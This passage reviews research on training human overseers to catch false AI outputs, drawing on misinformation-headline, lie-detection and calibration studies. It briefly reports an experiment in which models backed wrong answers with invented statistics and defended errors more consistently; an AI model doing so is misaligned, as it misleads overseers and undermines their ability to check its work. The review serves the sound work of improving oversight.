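The training also made people more inclined to call headlines false. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues argue that this is mostly a by-product of lower belief in false headlines, which fits the first two experiments, where ratings of true headlines barely changed. Experiment 3, however, has the best evidence of both improved skill and added suspicion. On a six-point scale, trained participants rated false headlines 0.44 points lower than untrained participants did, and true headlines 0.15 points lower.

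Labels and feedback seem to matter. In a supplementary study, people who went through nearly the same procedure without either became more suspicious but no better at telling true from false, though the study had no comparison group. The benefit may also be short-lived, since people from experiment 2 showed none when retested after 31 days. But the effect in that experiment was weak even at first, so we can infer little from this about how long a stronger one would last.

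Participants in these studies judged single headlines from a few words and a picture, whereas overseers read long AI outputs, often know the subject and can usually look things up. Overseers may therefore learn more from practice than headline readers do, but nobody has measured whether they do.

### Why the third experiment went from hard to easy

In experiment 2, the headlines got harder as the classification block went on, and participants' accuracy fell. They saw a score and a badge after every eight headlines, and their predictions show that they noticed the decline. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues suspected that this had discouraged participants from learning.

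To check, the researchers left out the 76 trained participants whose scores had dropped by at least three headlines out of eight. The remaining 165 did better than the untrained group (d = 0.28, Bayes factor = 4.34). This is weak support for the explanation, because the analysis removed people who did badly only from the trained group. The result was still a reason to reverse the order in experiment 3, so that scores and badges would improve during the block.

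Experiment 3 had the clearest result, but the new order may not be the reason, and the researchers warn against crediting it. The effect of 0.30 is almost identical to the 0.29 in experiment 1, where the headlines went from easy to hard. The Bayes factor is larger mainly because experiment 3 had twice as many participants. Other things also changed, including the test headlines and the "true" and "false" buttons, which no longer switched positions at random.

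### What could explain the difference from 2023

After the 2023 study, the researchers suspected that 42 headlines, each shown once, were too few. They pointed to an experiment on telling apart three categories of shapes, in which participants saw 32 examples of each category twice. The later training had 50% more headlines and added labelled examples, written comparisons and predictions.

The training headlines in 2023 also showed the news source, while the test headlines did not. Participants may have learned which outlets to trust, which was no help in the test. The later experiments removed the source from both training and test headlines. Overseers could learn a similar shortcut if their training items showed which AI system had written each answer.

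The difference may also be due to chance. The 2023 groups were so small that a true effect of 0.24 could easily have produced their results.

### How many items, and in what order

No experiment on headlines has compared different numbers of items. The training that had some effect used 64 items, so that is a reasonable minimum for a first course, and any higher target is a guess.

People may need fewer examples when the category is narrower. In *A Scalable, Versatile Approach for Improving Critical Thinking Skills*, Motz, Fyfe and colleagues (2022) taught people to spot six errors of reasoning, such as inferring a cause from a correlation. All 253 participants first read about the errors and tried seven examples. They were then randomly assigned to practise on 28 more scenarios, do similar exercises on unrelated psychology concepts, or do nothing more. In each practice scenario, participants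 chose which of the six errors, if any, a person had made, and then learned whether they were right.

Before and after the practice period, all participants explained in their own words what was wrong in six new scenarios. The practice group gained 1.33 correct answers out of six, compared with 0.46 for the group with unrelated exercises and 0.41 for the group without any. The test scenarios all contained an error, so the test did not measure false alarms. However, full marks required naming the main problem, so suspicion alone could not have raised the scores. This is the most relevant evidence for overseers who check arguments, although the scenarios were short and the test covered only the errors that people had practised spotting.

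Motz and colleagues also made participants repeat a set of seven scenarios if they got fewer than five right. A trainer who applies this rule to true/false items needs longer sets, because someone who guesses will get at least five out of seven right 23% of the time, but at least 15 out of 20 only about 2% of the time. Overseers who fail a set should get new items with the same kinds of error, since repeating the old ones would partly test their memory.

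The evidence does not favour ordering items from easy to hard or from hard to easy. If the true difference were 0.15, the gap between experiments 2 and 3, a trainer would need about 700 people per order to detect it reliably, so testing it is rarely worth the trouble. The most useful order is probably one in which every block is equally hard. In the 2023 study, accuracy fell from the first block of headlines to the third, but the blocks always came in the same order, so the researchers could not tell whether people had become bored or the headlines had become harder. With equally hard blocks, a rising score suggests learning and a falling one suggests fatigue. A trainer who goes from easy to hard should probably not show a running score.

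Starting with a few labelled examples has slightly better support. All three of the 2026 experiments began this way, and Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues cite earlier work in which people learned more from labelled examples followed by practice than from either alone. The people in that work were learning to read electrocardiograms, where the signs are visible, so the advantage may be smaller for written claims.

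### What feedback to give, and when

In the main studies, participants got immediate feedback that told them only whether their answer was right. No study has directly tested the timing or the content of feedback on this task, so the evidence on timing comes from studies of how people remember facts.

Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007), in *The Effect of Type and Timing of Feedback on Learning*, had people read 12 short passages and take a multiple-choice test on them. On a later test that required them to supply the answers, participants remembered more if the feedback had come after a delay. It made no difference whether they had seen the right answer or had kept choosing until they found it.

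Overseers have to learn how to find errors, and if feedback is delayed, they may no longer remember why they accepted a false statement. Delayed feedback would be better if they had to memorise the items. Trainers can combine the two by giving feedback at once and going over the mistakes again at the end of the session. This suggestion is a guess, but the extra review takes only a few minutes.

Overseers should get feedback on right answers as well as wrong ones. Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2008) found that feedback doubled the number of low-confidence correct answers that people retained. An overseer who correctly rejects an item on a hunch may not know what was wrong with it. Feedback on overseers' stated confidence is a separate exercise.

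The most important choice is probably whether the feedback explains the error. Feedback that only marks answers right or wrong works very well when fakes have visible signs. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues compare their results on headlines with similar training by Seabrooke and colleagues, in which people learned to tell real faces from AI-generated ones. The largest effect for faces was 1.82, six times the largest for headlines. They attribute the difference to visible features that give AI-generated faces away, whereas a headline about microchips in vaccines is false because of facts about vaccines, which practice on other headlines does not supply.

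Most errors in AI outputs resemble the headline in this respect. An overseer who is told only that an item is false learns almost nothing about how to catch the next error. An explanation can show the faulty step and a check that would have exposed it, such as the arithmetic in the calendar example. No study here compares the two kinds of feedback, but an explanation is already available if an expert wrote one when approving the item.

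A middle course is to have overseers name the kind of error. Motz and colleagues used this method, as did *Prebunking via Induction*, an experiment in two ninth-grade civics classes. Some students practised sorting social media posts by the features of misinformation they contained, while others had lessons on the same features followed by quizzes. The students who practised were better at telling real headlines from false ones in a new format, and did not become more sceptical in general. Two classes are a small sample, and neither study had a group that practised with only "true" and "false" as answers. Still, these studies are the best available reason to ask overseers what is wrong with an item as well as whether it is false.

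### Single claims or matched pairs

An overseer could see a true passage and its false version together and pick the false one, or could judge one passage alone. No study covered here compares the two formats for written claims. Comparison helps people notice what separates two categories. In an experiment on painting styles that Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues describe, seeing works by different artists side by side was as effective as seeing them in alternation, and both were better than seeing one artist's works in a row.

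Pairs are unsuitable as test questions, though, because overseers could find the error by comparing the two versions, which they can seldom do in real work. The sensible compromise is to have overseers judge a single passage and then show them the pair as feedback, with the change marked. They then practise the task they will face and still get the comparison. This recommendation is also a guess, but another advantage is that overseers read the correct version last.

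### When a false item stays in memory

Overseer training exposes people to many convincing falsehoods, some of which they may remember as facts. Multiple-choice tests carry the same risk, because most of the options a student reads are wrong.

In Roediger and Marsh (2005), *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, people took a multiple-choice test and later answered general knowledge questions without any options. Taking the first test helped them overall. But the more wrong options they had read, the smaller the benefit and the more often they gave one of those options as an answer, despite a warning not to guess. Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007) concluded that the benefits of testing outweigh this harm. They also attributed the false answers more to faulty reasoning than to familiarity with the wrong option. If that is right, the false items most likely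 to cause harm are those an overseer thought about and accepted.

Showing people the correct answers reduces the risk that they learn wrong ones from a test. In *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects* (2008), people who received feedback on a first test, either immediately or after a delay, gave fewer of its wrong options as answers on a later test. Feedback did not necessarily eliminate these errors.

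Repetition is a separate danger, because people tend to find a statement more believable when they have met it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues think they saw it in their 31-day follow-up, where participants rated the same test headlines again and were more inclined to call them true. The follow-up had no new headlines for comparison, so the change could have had another cause, such as suspicion wearing off. Nobody had told the participants which test headlines were false, and an organisation that tests its overseers without ever giving them the answers creates the same situation.

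The timing of feedback may also matter. The 2023 paper cites an experiment by Brashier and colleagues in which labelling headlines as false after people had read them improved later judgments more than labelling them before or during reading. It also cites studies that found advantages to warning people in advance. On balance, this evidence supports having overseers judge each item before they learn the answer, as in ordinary practice trials.

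These studies mostly involved general knowledge or news, and nobody appears to have measured how many false items overseers later believe. The harm could be greater for overseers, because the false items are fluent passages written to be convincing. It could also be smaller, because the correction comes within seconds.

### A debriefing procedure

The following steps apply these findings to overseer training. Nobody has tested them as a whole.

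1. **After each item**, show the label, the explanation and the correct statement. Leave the correct statement on the screen last, so that in the calendar example the overseer finishes by reading that the reform removed three leap years in every 400 years.
2. **At the end of each session**, go over every item that the overseer misjudged. This includes true items they rejected, since they may otherwise remember a fact as false. Start from the correct statement and explain why the mistaken reasoning was tempting, without repeating the false passage in full.
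3. **After the final test**, give the answers to the test items too. Overseers who will take another test later need new items for it.
4. **About a week later**, check what they remember with open questions, such as "How many leap years did the reform remove in every 400 years?" Open questions avoid showing the false statement again.
5. **Correct any false answers at once**, and rewrite or withdraw items that keep producing them.

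The check in step 4 needs a comparison group, because an overseer who gives the false number may never have known the right one. A few colleagues who have not seen the items can answer the same questions. If the overseers give the false number more often than these colleagues do, they probably learned it from the training.

An overseer who answers 20 questions without repeating a false answer from the training could still have an underlying rate of repeating them as high as 14%. The trainer should therefore pool all overseers' answers before concluding that the items have done no harm.

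## Teaching overseers the signs of a false statement

Overseers who practice with feedback have to work out for themselves which signs suggest that an item is false. A trainer can also tell them which signs to look for, which psychologists call cues. Most research on teaching cues comes from lie detection, in which people watch, hear or read a statement and decide whether the speaker is lying.

Untrained people are poor at telling lies from truths. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges who had no training or special aids. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the truths for lies, which gives a d′ of only about 0.2, compared with about 1.1 for the experts who checked an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The judges were also more inclined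 to believe a statement than to doubt it.

### What cue training has achieved

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies, with 3,614 participants in total, that compared trained people with an untrained group. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.40), so the average trained participant did better than about 63% of untrained participants.

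The gain is small in practice. Participants judged about 20 statements each, and on such a short test luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. People seem to differ little in their real ability to detect lies, so an effect of 0.33 standard deviations is roughly four points, which would raise accuracy from 54% to 58%.

Eleven of the studies reported accuracy on lies and truths separately. Training raised accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations, while the 0.06 gain on truths was indistinguishable from zero. If training had only made people more suspicious, their accuracy on truths would have fallen, so the average gain probably includes some real skill. But results on truths varied widely, with trained people doing significantly worse in three of the eleven studies and significantly better in six.

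The effect also depended on what the training taught.

| Content of the training | Studies | Effect on overall accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker says | 7 | 0.65 (0.47 to 0.84) |
| A combination of the other three | 9 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) |
| Body language and voice | 10 | 0.28 (0.17 to 0.38) |
| Feedback alone | 4 | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |

Training on verbal content, Hauch and colleagues' term for what the speaker says, teaches people to look for cues such as logical structure and rich detail. Truthful speakers also correct themselves more often and more readily admit that they have forgotten something. Five of the seven studies taught these cues as signs of truth, whereas the other kinds of training concentrated on signs of lying. The large effect could therefore come from the content cues, the focus on truth, or both.

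That focus matters because it can shift response bias. Hauch and colleagues describe an experiment by Masip and colleagues that used fake training with worthless cues. People taught supposed signs of lying called more statements lies, and those taught supposed signs of truth called more statements true. Giving overseers a list of warning signs will probably cause some extra false alarms even if the signs are useless.

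Feedback alone did little, and its effect fell to 0.06 without the one study that had found a large benefit. Hauch and colleagues point out that participants learned only whether the speaker had lied, not which cues they should have noticed. Practice on news headlines has the same limitation. Three studies that taught cues and also gave feedback found effects of 0.49, 0.54 and 1.50. These studies are too few and their results too varied to average, but they are a reason to combine cue training with feedback.

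Format also seemed to matter. Training of 20 minutes or less had no measurable effect, while sessions of 21 to 60 minutes had an effect of 0.39. Written instructions worked about equally well with or without a lecture, but a lecture or video alone did not work. Hauch and colleagues suggest that people benefit from rereading the material at their own pace. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, so giving overseers the cues in writing and allowing more than 20 minutes is only a sensible default.

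Two earlier reviews found larger effects. Frank and Feeley estimated 0.41 in 2003, and Driskell estimated 0.50 in 2012. According to Hauch and colleagues, both reviews treated several trained groups as independent evidence even when they shared one untrained group. Both also covered only published studies, which tend to report larger effects (0.37, compared with 0.20 for unpublished ones), and both missed relevant studies. The 13 that Driskell missed have an average effect of only 0.08. The missing studies probably matter most, because using a single result per study, which avoids the problem of shared untrained groups, raised Driskell's estimate slightly, to 0.54.

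### Why knowing the cues helps so little

A popular explanation for poor lie detection is that people look for the wrong signs. In 51 of the 58 countries in one survey, the most common belief about liars was that they avoid eye contact, which is not a valid sign of lying. If this were the main problem, teaching people the right signs should solve it.

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, found that people judge whether someone is lying by different cues from the ones they say they use. Eye contact correlated only weakly with judges' suspicion (−0.15). Suspicion correlated much more strongly with how incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49) the speaker seemed. Judges also suspected accounts with few details, and liars do give fewer details.

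To find out what limits accuracy, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model, which psychologists developed to study judgments based on uncertain cues. It treats accuracy as the correlation between whether people lied and whether judges thought they did. Under a simplifying assumption, this correlation is the product of three numbers:

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

- **0.36** is how well the measurable cues, in their best statistical combination, predict whether someone is lying.
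- **0.63** is how well the same cues predict the judges' verdicts. It would be 1 if judges applied the cues with perfect consistency.
- **0.93** is how closely the two predictions agree. It would be 1 if judges gave every cue the right relative weight.

The judges already weighted the cues almost correctly, so perfect weights would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to about 0.23. Applying those weights with perfect consistency would raise it to 0.36, the most that training in these cues could achieve. Hartwig and Bond concluded that it's better to make liars and truth tellers behave more differently, for example by changing how an interviewer questions them, than to teach people which cues are valid.

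The 0.93 is less certain than the other figures because Hartwig and Bond calculated it from them instead of measuring it. The calculation assumes that the part of lying the cues don't explain is unrelated to the part of the verdicts they don't explain. With more realistic assumptions, the figure is between 0.73 and 0.86, which means teaching could help more, but the weakness of the cues is still the largest limit.

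People judge much more accurately when the cues are good. Hartwig and Bond cite a review of 249 studies of other kinds of judgment, in which the cues predicted the truth with an average correlation of 0.80 and people's accuracy averaged 0.56. The important question for overseers is therefore whether AI outputs contain strong cues to their own errors or whether overseers must get better evidence elsewhere.

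### Training that adds suspicion or confidence

Police training is an example of teaching people weak cues. Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, showed videos of eight suspects, four of them guilty, denying a crime to 44 police investigators, 20 untrained students and 20 students trained to detect deception. The investigators were no better than the students at telling lies from truths. Participants with more training and experience were more inclined to think a suspect was lying, and the investigators were more confident than either group of students.

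The investigators were not randomly assigned to their job, so it may have attracted suspicious people instead of making people suspicious. But an earlier experiment by Kassin and Fong supports the same conclusion. Students they trained in the Reid technique, a police interviewing method popular in the United States, became less accurate and more confident. Blair later found a large benefit from training in the technique, however. Blair used interviews from real theft cases while Kassin and Fong used staged crimes, which may explain the difference.

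Training people to read faces has not worked either. Micro-expressions are very brief facial expressions that some psychologists believe reveal hidden emotions. In a trial with 90 participants, learning to recognise them did not improve lie detection. Such training may make people better at naming the expressions without helping them detect lies, if the expressions are only weakly related to lying. Overseers could likewise learn the warning signs without getting better at spotting false statements, so showing that the signs help requires a test on true and false items, not just a quiz on the signs.

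The most recent evidence on this gap is *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and colleagues, 2026), which asked 246 people whether each of 17 verbal cues, such as detail or contradictions, is more or less common in lies. The average participant got 5.5 right. Participants then judged eight statements about unpleasant experiences, half of them invented. Those who knew more about the cues rated the true statements as slightly more credible (a correlation of 0.14), but their ratings of the lies were no different (0.01). When participants had to choose between "truthful" and "deceptive", knowledge of the cues was not significantly related to accuracy on either kind of statement.

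Bogaard and colleagues did not teach anyone the cues, so their result cannot show what a course would achieve. It suggests that knowing a cue is not nearly enough to use it well. It also fits the review by Hauch and colleagues, in which content cues mainly helped people recognise truths.

### Which cues could apply to AI outputs

All this evidence comes from settings very different from AI oversight. Most participants were students who watched recordings of strangers and could not look anything up. An overseer usually reads a text, can check it against other sources, and does not need to know whether the system meant to deceive.

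Most cues to lying also depend on how human liars think and feel. Liars may speak in a higher voice because they are tense, and they may give fewer details because they are inventing an experience rather than remembering one. A language model can produce a false statement without intending to deceive. Its written answers have no vocal pitch, and it can supply details without remembering a real event.

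Detail is the cue most likely to mislead overseers, because it is a modest sign of truth in human accounts, but a model can invent a precise date or a full citation as easily as it can repeat a real one. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model supported wrong answers with invented statistics. An overseer who had learned to trust detail would have found those answers more believable.

Contradictions are a better candidate. If two sentences contradict each other, at least one is false, no matter who wrote them or why. Arithmetic that does not add up and conclusions that do not follow are likewise errors. But an answer without contradictions can still be wrong, and in that experiment the models' defenses of their errors became more consistent, so overseers should use other checks too.

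People who use AI systems already rely on such signs. In a survey in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across false or invented statements by a language model. More than half of this group said they recognised the statements mainly by the poor quality of the content, and one participant mentioned inconsistent answers. However, people can describe only the errors they noticed, so such a survey cannot capture the errors that matter most in overseer training, which appear in good, consistent text.

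### Tutorials on deceptive and machine-written text

Written text is closer to what an overseer checks than a video of a suspect is. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) trained people to spot fake hotel reviews. Their dataset contained 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 written by online workers who had imagined a stay. A simple statistical model could tell the two apart with 86% accuracy, and the researchers tried to teach people the patterns it had learned.

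The researchers divided 480 people into six groups. One had no training. Another read guidelines based on earlier research, for example that genuine reviews say more about the room's layout. Three groups practised on ten reviews each, which the researchers selected differently for each group. After each answer, these participants saw the correct label and the review with the words that had most influenced the model highlighted in colour. The last group had both guidelines and examples. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

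All five trained groups did better than the untrained one, but they reached only about 60% accuracy. The improvement was statistically significant for only two of the five tutorials, guidelines alone and randomly chosen examples alone. Examples that an algorithm selected to cover the most important words were no better than random ones. Participants' opinions did not reliably indicate how much a tutorial helped. Up to 90% of those who had both guidelines and examples found the tutorial useful, though their improvement was not statistically significant.

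Interviews with 16 students help explain the small effect. Of the 12 who had seen examples, seven memorised words or matched patterns, and all 12 were confused about why the highlighted words mattered. For instance, "Chicago" was a sign of a fake review, probably because people who imagine a stay mention the city instead of particular places. Students could apply that reason elsewhere, but the word helps only with reviews of Chicago hotels. Students who had only the guidelines complained that there were too many to remember and wanted to see them while judging.

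In a second experiment, participants also saw coloured highlights on the reviews they were judging, and their accuracy rose to about 70%. Lai and colleagues had earlier obtained similar results with almost no training, so most of this gain probably came from the highlights and not from the tutorial. The study is old and used simple models, but its lesson for trainers is still relevant, because an overseer who memorises a sign without knowing the reason for it cannot tell when the sign stops working.

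Newer research has mostly tested whether people can recognise text written by AI, and there the gains are larger. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), 254 native Czech speakers read 17 pairs of short passages, with one passage in each pair written by a person and the other by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Nobody told the participants what to look for. Those who learned the correct answer after each pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who learned their results only at the end.

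Without feedback, participants tended to assume wrongly that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Feedback weakened this assumption without removing it, which explains part of the improvement. Milička and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared three brief forms of instruction. All three improved performance, but only training with examples and an explanation of the relevant cues had a significant effect.

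Experience alone may teach people to recognise AI-written text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) tested people on 60 articles, half of them written by AI. Non-experts did about as well as chance, while five people with much experience of AI writing tools were highly accurate without extra training. Five is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that AI text has a recognisable style that people can learn.

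Recognising an AI system's style is of little use to overseers, though, because all the outputs they judge, true and false, come from one. It could even do harm if overseers came to treat a typical AI phrase as evidence of an error. The studies show that people can learn cues quickly when the text contains strong ones, but not that factual errors leave such cues. In a well-made training set, the false items have the same style as the true ones.

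### What to teach

The evidence supports teaching overseers checks that would expose an error, not impressions of the text. The result of a check depends on whether the statement is true, while an impression, such as that the text sounds overconfident, would change if another model reworded the same claim.

This rule follows from the lens model. Training people to read weak cues better can achieve little, but checking a claim gives them a strong new cue. For example, an overseer who opens a cited study and finds that it reports the opposite no longer needs to judge the citation by how trustworthy it looks.

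For each of the six kinds of error that a training set should include, the table lists a suggested check and an impression that could lead an overseer to skip it.

| Kind of error | Check to teach | Misleading impression |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | Recalculate it from other figures, or look it up | An exact number looks well researched |
| Invented source | Find the source and read the relevant passage | A complete citation looks genuine |
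| Reversed cause | Ask which came first, and what else could explain the supposed effect | The two things obviously go together |
| Overstated scope | Search for one exception | Confident wording sounds expert |
| Invalid reasoning step | Try the step on the smallest or most extreme case | A tidy layout looks rigorous |
| Omission | Ask what would happen to someone who followed the text exactly | A long answer looks complete |

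No trial has compared overseers who learned these checks with overseers who learned warning signs, so the rule is an inference from research on other tasks. The closest support is the larger effect of teaching people to attend to what a speaker says. But even those content cues were only signs of truth or falsehood, while a good check can establish whether a statement is true.

Trainers should explain the reason for each check and show at least one true item that passes it. To teach the check for an invalid step, they could pair the false proof that any two natural numbers are equal with a sound proof that holds even in the smallest case. The list of checks should be short enough to stay on the screen while overseers work, since the students in the hotel study could not remember theirs.

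Overseers rarely have time to check every sentence. If they check only the sentences that look suspicious, they will miss plausible falsehoods. They should start with the claims that would do the most damage if they were wrong, however convincing those claims sound.

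## Training overseers to state accurate confidence

An overseer's stated confidence helps a team decide which judgments need a second check. For example, a team might accept every judgment made with at least 85% confidence and send the rest to a second overseer. Among 50 judgments at 90% confidence, the team would expect about five mistakes. If the overseer is right only 76% of the time at that confidence, the team will accept about 12 mistakes without a second check.

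Accurate confidence may also help when a developer trains a model on the overseer's verdicts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) cites research in which well-calibrated judgments from human annotators improved the training data and the AI systems trained on it. However, most experiments on making people's confidence more accurate used general-knowledge questions, pictures or forecasts, and few involved an AI system.

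### How to score confidence

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the result, which counts as 1 for a right judgment and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an overseer says 90% on 50 items and is right on 38 of them, or 76%. Each right judgment adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81, so the mean is

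(38 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81) / 50 = 0.202.

If the overseer had said 76% every time, the score would have been 0.182. The difference of about 0.02 is the square of the 14-point gap between confidence and accuracy. No other single number would have scored better, so an overseer paid according to the Brier score gains nothing by overstating or understating their confidence.

An overseer who judges 38 of 50 items correctly and states 76% confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but a manager can't tell from those ratings which 12 judgments are wrong. Confidence also has to be lower on wrong judgments than on right ones to help the manager choose which to check again. AI systems can have the same problem. On some of the datasets in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model's confidence was about the same whether its answer was right or wrong.

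A calibration table shows more than a single score does. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, used the following one, for an invented person who answered 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Times used | Times right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 60% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 70% | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| 75% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
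| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 100% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

This person's average confidence and accuracy are both 72%, but only because two errors cancel out. The person is right more often than they expect when guessing, and wrong on a fifth of the answers they call certain. The usual calibration score prevents this canceling by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each row, then averaging over all the answers. The score here is 0.018, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff call people "pretty well calibrated" if they score below 0.010.

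Explaining all this to people does not make them better calibrated. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave about half of their 71 participants the three-page instructions that the table came from, and gave the others a short version. Everyone then answered 200 general-knowledge questions. Both groups were about ten points overconfident, and only six people scored below 0.010.

Changing how people record their confidence does not seem to help either. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) had people sort their answers into piles by how sure they felt, then give each pile a probability. Participants were still wrong on about 20% of the answers they called certain.

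### Feedback on confidence and lessons on the subject

Personal feedback works better. In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people make 200 judgments in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback on their calibration after each session. Participants improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

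Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared this kind of feedback with lessons in art history. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who had not studied the subject. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods. Half the slides had proved easy and half hard in a trial with other students.

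The researchers then randomly divided the students into three groups. One group received a personal calibration graph and a few minutes of advice, mainly to avoid unjustified extreme probabilities. Another had a 30-minute lesson on the features of each period and then practised on 20 slides. The third did an unrelated task. Finally, everyone judged 100 new slides. The table shows accuracy and average confidence in being right, calculated from the students' answers.

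| Group and slides | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback, hard | 56% | 58% | 75% | 69% |
| Calibration feedback, easy | 73% | 75% | 77% | 72% |
| Art history lesson, hard | 57% | 71% | 75% | 90% |
| Art history lesson, easy | 74% | 81% | 78% | 92% |
| Neither, hard | 58% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Neither, easy | 75% | 79% | 80% | 82% |

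Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides from 19 points to 11 but did not improve discrimination. The lesson improved discrimination, but the students' confidence rose at least as much as their accuracy. On the easy slides, their overconfidence grew from 4 points to 11. Stone and Opel suggest that the lesson presented the features of each period as firm rules, so students overestimated how much they had learned.

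Explaining errors to overseers and teaching them how to check claims resembles the art history lesson. Such training may therefore help overseers catch more errors but leave them overconfident, unless they also get feedback on their confidence. Feedback about discrimination is no substitute for teaching the subject. Stone and Opel report that in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), football forecasters who were given their discrimination scores did not improve on any measure.

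The effect on confidence is harder to predict when overseers learn only whether each judgment was right. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites two studies in which such feedback did not improve calibration, but other studies have found a benefit. Stone and Opel think the result depends on whether the feedback gives people an accurate idea of how well they are doing. They describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people got feedback on five questions that looked easy but were hard. On the next 30 questions, these people were slightly underconfident, while people without feedback were overconfident. Plausible false items are also harder than they look, so ordinary practice could unintentionally make overseers less confident.

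### When lower confidence looks like better calibration

The calibration feedback in Stone and Opel's experiment lowered confidence on both hard and easy slides. This helped on the hard slides but turned slight overconfidence into slight underconfidence on the easy ones. Fischhoff and colleagues had already warned that people might respond to feedback by mechanically lowering their stated confidence, which helps only if the training items and the later items are equally hard.

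The clearest example is Kelly and Mandel (2024), *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, in which 70 Canadian intelligence analysts took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. Before and after the course, they judged 20 true/false statements comparing the populations of two cities and answered 20 questions by giving a range they were 90% sure contained a city's population.

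The analysts were overconfident about their ranges before the course and much less so afterwards (an improvement of 1.17 standard deviations). On the true/false statements, they started out underconfident and became more so (by 0.37 standard deviations). Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident rather than better at knowing when they were right. Testing only the ranges would have made the course look highly effective.

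The study had no untrained group for comparison, and 20 questions give only a rough measure of one person's calibration. But the course content supports the explanation, because the course covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence and taught analysts to assume their answer was wrong and think of reasons why. The course did harm on true/false statements, which are the closer match to what overseers do.

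Doctors can show the same pattern. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 residents diagnosed 12 cases, and feedback did not improve their calibration overall. On the cases they got right, residents who received feedback were more underconfident than those who did not. This last result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the analysts' results.

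Seeing how confident an AI system is can also make a person less confident. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancer. They first practised with feedback on 100 images, then saw an AI system's prediction after each judgment, and finally worked alone. The system was right 94% of the time. One version gave cautious probabilities, another gave probabilities that matched its accuracy, and a third gave only a verdict.

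Only the people who saw the cautious version became better calibrated. Their calibration score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where lower is better. Their accuracy rose by about four percentage points, but the other two groups improved by about three, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers think much of the calibration gain came from a general shift towards caution. This training is easy to provide because it needs no personal feedback, but the participants were very overconfident to begin with, and overseers who are already too cautious would probably become less well calibrated.

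A general shift in confidence is still worthwhile if people are overconfident about judgments in their actual work. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts of world events by 2,860 people over three years. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of online training that warned against overconfidence and included a test with feedback. Among people who worked alone, average overconfidence was 4.3 points without training and 2.0 points with it. Trained forecasters were 1.4 points less confident and 0.8 points more accurate, so most of the benefit came from lower confidence.

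Forecasters could look things up and had weeks or months to revise their answers, so forecasting resembles careful review more than taking a quiz does. Even so, only 84% of the events they called certain happened. Forecasters with more years in the competition were no better calibrated than newer ones, even though both groups regularly saw their Brier scores. An organisation therefore can't assume that overseers will become well calibrated through experience.

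### Testing with easy and hard items

A trainer can detect whether training has lowered an overseer's confidence on all items by including easy items in the test and reporting their results separately. In this invented example, an overseer judges 100 hard and 100 easy items before training and 100 of each afterwards. For simplicity, accuracy stays the same, and in each test the overseer gives all the hard items one confidence level and all the easy items another.

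| | Accuracy | Confidence before | After a general lowering | After a real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard items | 60% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Easy items | 90% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| All items | 75% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| Brier score, all items | | 0.185 | 0.175 | 0.165 |

In both of the last two columns, overall confidence matches accuracy and the Brier score improves. Only the separate rows show that lowering confidence across the board has made the overseer underconfident on easy items.

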